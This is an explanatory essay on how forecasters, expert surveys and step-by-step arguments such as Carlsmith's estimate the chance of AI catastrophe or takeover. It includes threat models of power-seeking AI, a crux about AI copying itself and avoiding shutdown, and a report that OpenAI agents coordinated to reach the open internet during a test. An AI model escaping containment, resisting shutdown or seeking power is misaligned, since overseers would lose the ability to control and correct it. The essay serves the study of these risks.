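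The other explanation is that people who are already worried go into safety research. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 AI researchers, 1,000 put the risk at 40% and the other 9,000 put it at 2%. If one in five of the worried group and one in a hundred of the others take up safety work, the new field has 200 worried members and 90 unworried ones. Without anyone changing their mind, the field's median is 40%, while the median for all 10,000 is 2%.

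Self-selection can also lower estimates of risk. People who think advanced AI may well kill everyone have a reason not to build it, and some who do build it resign, as Coxon did. A survey of the remaining developers will therefore lean towards people who find the risk acceptable. Surveys can also miss sceptics. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he objected to how it framed the questions.

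In a small experiment relevant to the dispute, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. He then asked again how much they agreed with the nine statements. Concern rose slightly overall, but he found no clear effect. Only 87 people reached this stage, and the readings took under five minutes, so the result is evidence against quick persuasion but provides little evidence about whether years of study would change people's views.

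Following people over time would give better evidence. A safety fellowship could ask all applicants for their probability of a bad outcome, choose among equally qualified candidates by lot, and ask those admitted and those rejected again two years later. If studying AI safety makes people more worried, estimates should rise among those admitted relative to those rejected. If worried people choose to study it, estimates should start high and the two groups should stay close. Researchers could also pay sceptics to spend several months on the strongest arguments from both sides. The tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months was similar, and neither group persuaded the other much. This favours the self-selection explanation, at least among people who already have firm views.

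Neither explanation would show whose estimate is right. A student who reads mostly the work of worried people may become worried whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, the people who noticed it first would be the most likely to choose to work on it.

### A rule for weighing a self-selected sample

The first step is to work out how little the sample settles about the wider group. If it covers a share c of that group, and a share s of the sample holds some view, the share of the whole group that holds it lies between

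c × s and c × s + (1 − c).

Half of the summit respondents gave 25% or more. If the critic was right that their circle makes up about 30% of the field, and the respondents were typical of that circle, then between 15% and 85% of all specialists would give 25% or more. The summit's median could be far too high or too low for the field as a whole. Narrowing the range would require evidence about the other 70% of the field, not a bigger survey of the same circle.

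The second step is to ask which answers the choice of respondents made more likely, and to give more weight to answers in the opposite direction. High estimates are expected from a meeting on existential risk, but a quarter of the respondents there gave 14% or less, even though many of them had built careers on the danger. Nanda's 10% is harder to weigh, because his job at DeepMind would suggest a lower figure and his inclusion in Palisade's series a higher one. A 10% estimate from a randomly chosen DeepMind engineer would be much stronger evidence of what people inside the company believe.

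## What forecasting tournaments and panels produced

Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists mostly reach people who chose to work on AI. Forecasting tournaments also include people chosen for their record of predicting other things, and reward all participants for debating and revising their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the best-known tournament on threats to humanity in 2022, and followed it with a smaller debate and a standing panel.

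### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in June 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, more than four months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, while others worked on threats such as nuclear war and pandemics.

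Everyone first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. FRI rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For outcomes too distant to check, it used reciprocal scoring.

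FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median probabilities that AI would be the cause:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

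Superforecasters worried more about nuclear weapons than about AI, and gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. They put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 at one in a million.

Press accounts often give only one group's figures. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes the 2.1% and the 0.38% to 89 superforecasters "and other experts", but 89 was the number of experts. The AI specialists among them gave the much higher figures, which Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* reports. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom The Irish Times quotes, writes that predictions differ so much "because we are clueless", though she suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Her first point is reasonable, since 0.38% and 3% can't both be good estimates. But she also compared the superforecasters'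 figures with nine other forecasters' estimate of a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200. That estimate is for a different outcome and date, so some of the spread she noticed isn't disagreement.

The two groups' estimates barely moved closer together, even though the groups exchanged millions of words. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) calls this the most puzzling scientific question the tournament raised. If two people reason well, trust each other's honesty and share what they know, their estimates should converge.

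One possible explanation for the disagreement is that many participants didn't try very hard. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is contradictory. If lack of effort was the problem, a smaller group who worked harder should have come closer to agreeing.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

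*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes a project in April and May 2023 in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. FRI recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all experts, whom FRI found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

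The participants had eight weeks to read, debate online and talk on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Both sides estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

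The worried group's median fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the figures don't show how common either view is. The definition is also narrow. A reader replied that it covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he feared, because he saw no reason why most takeovers would lead to economic collapse or the death of nearly everyone. FRI answered that it had struggled to define a permanent dystopia precisely enough to forecast, and that its worried advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the problem. As a check, it also asked about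 the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1% and the worried group's to 32%, so the two groups still disagreed widely about a less extreme outcome.

### What would change their minds

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100 as much as possible. FRI gives the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%:

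0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The average has to equal her present estimate, because if she expected to be less worried in 2030, she should already be less worried now. The same is true of a sceptic. So if two people agree on how likely the event is, they can't normally expect the answer to bring them closer on average, which means a good crux has to be an event they give different probabilities.

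One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without it. Even so, FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

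In 2026, METR described how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated to reach the open internet during a test, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. This is the kind of real demonstration that the sceptics had said would influence them more than theory, and it comes close to the crux about self-copying and avoiding shutdown, though it doesn't settle it.

The two sides would mostly have changed their forecasts in response to different evidence, so news that reassured one might not have affected the other. The worried group's best cruxes (the questions whose answers would most change their forecasts) were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power. Many commonly discussed topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were poor cruxes for both.

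A very informative question for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. FRI thinks this is mostly because a change of mind among people they trust would indicate important new evidence. Participants may also be partly deferring to their peers, in which case agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why the gap remained

FRI found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides hadn't listened to each other. Every participant spent at least 25 hours on the project, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also broadly agreed that powerful AI was coming. Each side's median probability was close to 90% that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

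The worried group and the sceptics disagreed much more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for very capable AI, and how well society would respond.

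The two groups reached these answers through different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and were more willing to follow a long argument to an alarming conclusion. Both habits are reasonable, since a long argument can fail at any step and a rule that the world changes slowly will miss the rare occasions when it doesn't.

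The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would have at least one of several very bad effects, and the median sceptic gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) took this to mean that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is right, but FRI had both extended the deadline by more than 900 years and added outcomes such as the loss of half the population or a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the broader definition, and the results don't show how much.

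Several sceptics considered themselves concerned about AI risk. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. The project later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). FRI also used interviews to look for better cruxes. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 21 AI experts and three superforecasters helped produce 75 forecasting questions about AI risk.

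### The panel's forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, FRI asked the members of LEAP, its standing panel, about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, as in the 2022 tournament. This time it asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

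| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI sums this up as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

As in LEAP's first round, rapid progress means AI that can match or surpass the best humans, at physical as well as mental tasks. Anyone who wants a single probability of catastrophe has to decide how likely each scenario is, including the moderate one in between, for which FRI's summary gives no figures. The calculation is

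P(catastrophe) = the sum, over the scenarios, of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe, given the scenario).

Suppose a reader gives 25% to slow progress, 50% to moderate and 25% to rapid. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, her probability of catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. Another reader, who thinks AI has almost entered the rapid scenario, gives 5% to slow, 15% to moderate and 80% to rapid. His probability is between 8.4% and 9.6%. Both can accept all the experts' estimates of the danger and still reach quite different totals.

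The 23% that AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* presents as the experts' odds of rapid progress mixes probabilities with predicted votes, so readers can't use it as those odds either. FRI had to correct the figure for this reason. The description of the rapid scenario also includes physical work, so impressive software alone wouldn't show that AI has reached it.

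Speed alone may not explain the gap between 2% and 10%, because whatever makes progress rapid, such as weak regulation, could also make a catastrophe more likely. Still, panelists on both sides saw a danger in speed itself, because it would give society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

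In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, while LEAP's experts gave 10% even when assuming it. The lower figure probably reflects which experts were chosen, since four years of fast progress gave them little reason to worry less. LEAP's figures are also hard to compare with the 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey, which also counts people losing control of their future, something that can happen without anyone dying.

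FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the remaining dangers were large enough on their own.

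### Smaller disasters and lost democracies

The superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction, but they thought AI would probably cause serious harm. When FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts saw even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance of one by then (0.62 × 0.5). Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

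Another question was closer to the fear of permanent human rule. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance that two of the eight would become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25%, because AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

According to Insider.gr, Bloomberg called FRI's surveys the best attempt it knew of to answer whether AI will kill us all. Bloomberg's own answer was "probably not", though it found the odds worryingly high. The panel is a good source on those odds, but it was asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, which the other nine-tenths could survive.

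### What the panel expects to go well

FRI devoted LEAP's next survey, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, to AI's benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these median expert forecasts:

| Measure | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
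| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly growth of advanced economies in 2050 | about 2% | – | 5% |
| Yearly growth of developing economies in 2050 | 4.4% (2025) | – | close to 6% |

These gains are large, since an economy growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years and one growing by 5% doubles in 14. Experts also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies would reach at least 10% in 2050.

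Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Several thought AI might help more by reducing poverty. Many expected life expectancy to rise most for the rich, while optimists thought AI would help tackle the main causes of death for all Americans.

Developing economies gain less in these forecasts. Some panelists argued that AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual path out of poverty, in which workers move from less productive jobs to more productive ones.

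To estimate what AI is worth to its users, FRI asked experts how much American chatbot users would, on average, need to be paid to give up access for a month. The median expert estimated about $450 for 2026 and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users who would demand very large sums pull this average up, so the typical user probably values AI much less.

Panelists didn't expect people to feel much better about their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, people worldwide rated their lives at 5.44 on average in 2025. Most forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, regardless of how AI developed, and no group's median was above 6.1. Forecasters noted that the rating had hardly changed during a financial crisis and a pandemic. Some also expected the new wealth to stay with a few people, or feared that people would lose their sense of purpose.

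FRI's title makes this sound bleaker than it is. The forecasts for life satisfaction stop at 2040, while those for health and growth run to 2050 or 2100, so much of the "health and wealth" would arrive after the last forecast of life satisfaction. People also rate their lives against the best life they can imagine. If AI raises that standard, their ratings could stay flat even as their lives improve.

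These figures are estimates of how large certain benefits would be in a middling case, not probabilities of a good outcome. The median expert expects Americans to live to 95 after rapid progress, but also sees a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity first. That danger barely affects a median forecast of life expectancy, because the median depends on the middle of the range and a catastrophe lies at one end.

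### Forecasts by machines

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. The specialised ones combine language models with tools for gathering news and data. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup is a contest in predicting all kinds of events. In July, FRI had found that the best AI systems matched superforecasters on its own set of questions.

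Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that FRI had compared constantly improving AI with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to defend them, but the objection is sound. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where AIs beat people who were competing at the same time.

Tetlock and others have used AI forecasters to build the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which covers disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of the world's population. According to Harford, the forecast chance of AI causing the largest of these is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The forecast for a catastrophe from any cause is 8.5% by 2050. LEAP's experts gave similar estimates for AI, between 0.08% and 1% for 2030 and between 1% and 5% for 2050, depending on the scenario.

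A good record in forecasting contests is little evidence of accuracy in predicting how advanced AI will turn out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post based on conversations with people at FRI, explains where AI forecasters remain unproven. About a year earlier, FRI had found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Nobody has tested them on forecasts spanning decades. Both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because they usually start from how often similar things happened in the past.

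Some experts reply that this could be one mistake repeated across many related questions, and that it may not continue. If it does, the AI forecasters probably underestimate catastrophe too, since LEAP's experts think faster progress makes it more likely. Telling an AI to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because FRI's researchers said the AI then raises its answers to every question about AI without working out what fast progress would lead to.

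FRI is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Unlike the real world, a saved game can be replayed many times with one thing changed, so researchers can measure the effect of that change and compare it with the forecast.

### Why 241 language models said about 10%

A much simpler approach is to ask ordinary chatbots. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%.

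The models agreed with one another far more than the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

Developers train language models on much of the same text, including news stories about expert surveys, so these results shouldn't be counted as 241 separate opinions. In fact, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' later training. Half of the models came out before March 2026, so they can't have copied the 10% median from AI Impacts' latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September. But the models could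 have picked up similar figures from the earlier surveys, which had medians of 5% and 10% and means of 14% to 20%.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same best guess but a higher worst case. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some information about their own abilities, but says the results don't show this. Capable models may instead have retained more of the literature on AI risk, much of it written by people worried about AI.

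Newer models' estimates were no higher than older models', but they varied less from model to model. If the estimates came from self-knowledge, they should probably have risen as the models became more capable. As a better test, Kauk suggests keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and checking whether its estimate is still 10%.

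## How to build an estimate from separate steps

Kauk's language models gave their 10% in a single answer, as most people do in surveys. A forecaster can also list the things that would have to happen before an outcome, estimate each one and multiply. Multiplying Shlegeris's probability of a takeover by Greenblatt's probability that a takeover ends in extinction was a case with two steps. With three, the rule is

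P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

This equation always holds, so a wrong answer has to come from the numbers or the choice of steps. The conditions are the hard part, because to estimate the probability of C, a forecaster has to imagine a world where A and B have already happened and allow for everything she would have learned from that.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems with the wrong objectives permanently take power from humanity. He left out other dangers, such as people using AI to gain power for themselves.

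He had in mind systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. The table gives his probability for each step, assuming all the earlier ones happened. The last column adds ten percentage points to each figure, except the sixth, which is capped at 100%.

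| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
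| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 13% |

His own figures multiply to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith gave the second step 80% rather than more because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without any one system planning like an agent. He gave the third step only 40%, partly because developers may be able to train away most of the power-seeking they can observe. At the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but doubted that every developer would heed them. He gave the fifth 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of humans losing power altogether. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a step, for instance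 if someone deploys a dangerous system by accident.

Few people could say whether their probability for a question like these is 65% or 75%, yet raising the figures by ten points more than doubles the product, and lowering all six by ten points cuts it to 1.6%. A ten-point change has the most effect when made to the smallest factors. Raising just one of the 40% figures to 50% lifts the product to 6.4%, while raising the 80% to 90% lifts it to only 5.8%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

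One way to handle this uncertainty is to give each step a range of probabilities. Bates did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, and his best estimate was about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argued that averages mislead when the possible values differ so widely, and that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That may be true, but most people are asking for the overall probability of a catastrophe, which requires averaging across the possible worlds. Someone who gives 90% to a world where the risk is 1%, and 10% to a world where it is 50%, probably lives in the safer one, but her overall probability of a catastrophe is still 5.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%) because she doesn't know which world she is in.

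### How 5% became more than 10%

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, and he explained why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He had put the chance that people would develop the dangerous kind of system at 65%, so his earlier 5% estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if they did (0.05 ÷ 0.65). When he imagined facing machines that outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion, he didn't expect to feel 92% sure that all would be well.

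If he kept the first step at 65%, an overall estimate above 10% implies a probability above 15% once such systems exist. By the rules of probability, he should have expected at most a 50% chance that his estimate would ever double, and it doubled in about a year. He acknowledged that worrying evidence may have justified the change, but thought he might have been wrong in 2021.

Carlsmith recognises that expecting to feel afraid is weak evidence of danger. Someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash now because they know they will panic on the plane. He trusts his future self more on AI because he will have seen much more of it by then, but he calls this a judgement call. Dividing the total probability by the probability of the first step is useful even for people who disagree with him about that, because it gives them a figure they may never have considered.

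### When one cause moves several steps

Suppose a disaster requires three failures: developers cut corners in testing, regulators miss the danger, and nobody shuts the system down in time. A forecaster gives each failure a 50% probability and multiplies the three probabilities to get 12.5%.

But all three depend on how carefully the world treats AI. She thinks a careful world and a careless one are equally likely, and gives each failure an 80% chance in the careless world and 20% in the careful one. Each failure still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is

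0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26.

Her first answer was less than half of this because she multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent. The correct factors are 50%, 68% and 76%. They rise because each failure makes it more likely that she is in the careless world, where the next failure is more likely.

Carlsmith avoided the simplest form of this mistake by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He still warned that people may treat the steps as less connected than they are, because it is hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. He later considered changing his fifth factor for this reason, since if AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, it may also be able to do far more.

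An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. A disaster on that scale might frighten governments into preventing the next one. Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the report's reviewers, doubted this, pointing out that the coronavirus pandemic had not led the world to ban the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Someone who agrees with Soares should use a higher fifth factor than someone who agrees with Carlsmith, even if both think the AI systems would be equally dangerous.

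### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that long chains of steps tend to produce probabilities that are too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president, all of which Trump got through. Yudkowsky, as quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), says that people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, or don't adjust it enough. They also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Finally, they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any event look unlikely.

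Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death, would let doctors revive him. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he saw no other likely route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He conceded that an early version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

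Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying together the shares who get through each stage of a sale, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. This is good evidence that the method works when its inputs are sound. But businesses can measure those shares from past customers, and nobody can measure the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps that way.

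Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* supports the same objection with arithmetic. If someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every step, each probability will be near one half and the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ, where n is the number of steps. The product is then about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

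Carlsmith had also tried a three-step version, with 65% for the systems being possible, 35% for the difficulty of making them safe and 20% for catastrophe. The result was about 5%, as it was with six steps. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith already knew his six-step answer and was trying to be consistent. Soares's own figures for three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he then tried all six steps, he got 69%. He had predicted this drop, but he is only one person and he was looking for it.

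A long chain of steps doesn't have to give a low probability. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through eleven claims, any of which would be a reason not to expect doom, so doom requires all eleven to be false. If each had a 50% chance of being false, the product would be 1 in 2,048. The post's probabilities average about 92%, which gives a product of 42.22%. Lowering each by two percentage points would reduce the product to about 33%, so the decimals are meaningless.

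The writer then gave 60% of the weight to a superforecaster median of 0.88%, which produced the figure in the title. A year earlier, the writer had got 37.5% from the eleven claims and cut it to 3.38% with adjustments for bias and other factors. The writer now considers that method of adjustment completely wrong. Most of the increase since then came from replacing it with a milder adjustment, and little came from new answers to the eleven claims.

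Some outcomes really do need many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Breaking that into steps is the right way to see how improbable it is. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, says that a low product may come from a biased method or from an outcome that truly depends on many steps, and that people should give some probability to each explanation. He leans towards the second for AI. Because either explanation may be right, a forecaster can't correct for the fallacy simply by raising every product.

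### Too many roads to disaster

The opposite mistake is to list many ways an event could happen and give each a modest probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* treats this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a forecaster lists ten ways an AI catastrophe could happen and gives each a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

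But perhaps all ten roads require an AI system that its developers can't control, and she gives that only a 20% chance. Then their combined probability can't be more than 20%.

### Survival as the thing that needs every step

Carlsmith knew that wording could affect his answer, so he also restated the argument in terms of avoiding the catastrophe. In that version, humanity is safe from this danger if the systems prove impossible to build by 2070, if nobody has a strong incentive to build them, or if any of four other conditions holds. He put the chance of avoiding the catastrophe at 95%.

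Soares replied that this doesn't deal with his objection. Carlsmith had made disaster depend on six things all happening, and safety on any one of six. Middling answers then favour safety in both versions. To test for this, Soares said, a forecaster should also describe survival as something that needs several steps. He gave an illustration in which humanity survives to 2070 only if

- it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%),
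- alignment turns out to be pretty easy (75%), and
- researchers take the problem seriously and are competent (60%).

These multiply to 22.5%. Soares said they weren't his real numbers, and Carlsmith found the example helpful but saw its weak point. Humanity might survive without all three, for instance if AI arrives early but alignment is very easy. Suppose the chance of survival is 95% when all three conditions hold and 50% when at least one fails. Then it is

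0.225 × 0.95 + 0.775 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60.

The estimate rises from 22.5% to 60% once it allows for survival without all three conditions. Soares's point still holds, because Carlsmith's original chain similarly leaves out catastrophes that happen without all of its conditions. Carlsmith tried to correct for this, but added only a percentage point or two.

Another reviewer thought the report should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just how it might avoid catastrophe before a given date. This is a stricter standard for safety, since a world that gets through 2070 by luck would not meet it.

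### How far apart the reviewers were

Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers, philosophers, an academic computer scientist and others to review Carlsmith's report. Twelve reviews are public, and 21 superforecasters later reviewed the report too. Soares put the risk at more than 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad now thinks even that is too high, and isn't convinced that anyone can usefully estimate the risk.

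Multiplying the steps makes such gaps easier to produce. Six steps of 94% each give about 69%, while six of about 8% each give one in five million. The two reviewers disagree enormously, but a ratio of nearly four million between their totals corresponds to an average ratio of about 12 at each step.

The steps also show where people disagree. In the three-step version, Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Soares gives 1.3 times the probability that the systems will be possible, 2.7 times the probability that safe ones will be much harder to build, and almost five times the probability of catastrophe after that. More evidence about when advanced AI will arrive would therefore do little to narrow the gap. It would be more useful for them to discuss what happens after someone deploys a dangerous system.

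### Building an estimate of your own

The forecaster who divided 100% among five kinds of world in 2060 gave 80% to someone building advanced AI and 16% to an AI takeover. She could check the 16% like this:

1. Write down a direct estimate before thinking about any steps. She already has hers, 16%.
2. Choose a small number of steps that raise different questions. She picks three: someone builds advanced AI, developers deploy a system with dangerous goals, and that system takes control.
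3. Put each condition into the question. "It is 2050, and developers have deployed an advanced AI system with dangerous goals. How likely is it to take control by 2060?" She answers 80%, 40% and 25%, which multiply to 8%.
4. Look for a cause that several steps share. She realises that a world that had deployed such a system would probably be careless in other ways too, so she raises the 25% to 35%. The product is now 11%.
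5. Add the cases that skip a step. A system might escape during testing, before anyone deploys it. She gives takeover a 5% chance if advanced AI exists but developers deploy nothing dangerous, which adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 5%, or 2.4%. The total is about 14%.
6. Compare the total with the direct estimate, and work out what would have to change for them to agree. To get back to 16%, she would have to raise the 35% to more than 42%. She finds that harder to believe than a total of 14%, so she lowers her direct estimate. If she had found the 42% easier to believe, she should have changed the step.
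7. Start again with the good outcome as the target, and make it depend on several things going right.

Her direct estimate for flourishing was 20%. For the seventh step, she decides that flourishing requires advanced AI (80%), no AI takeover (83%), no permanent rule by a small group (88%), benefits that reach nearly everyone (50%) and no terrible moral mistake that people overlook (50%). Each percentage is the probability of meeting that requirement if the earlier ones are met, and multiplying them gives about 15%.

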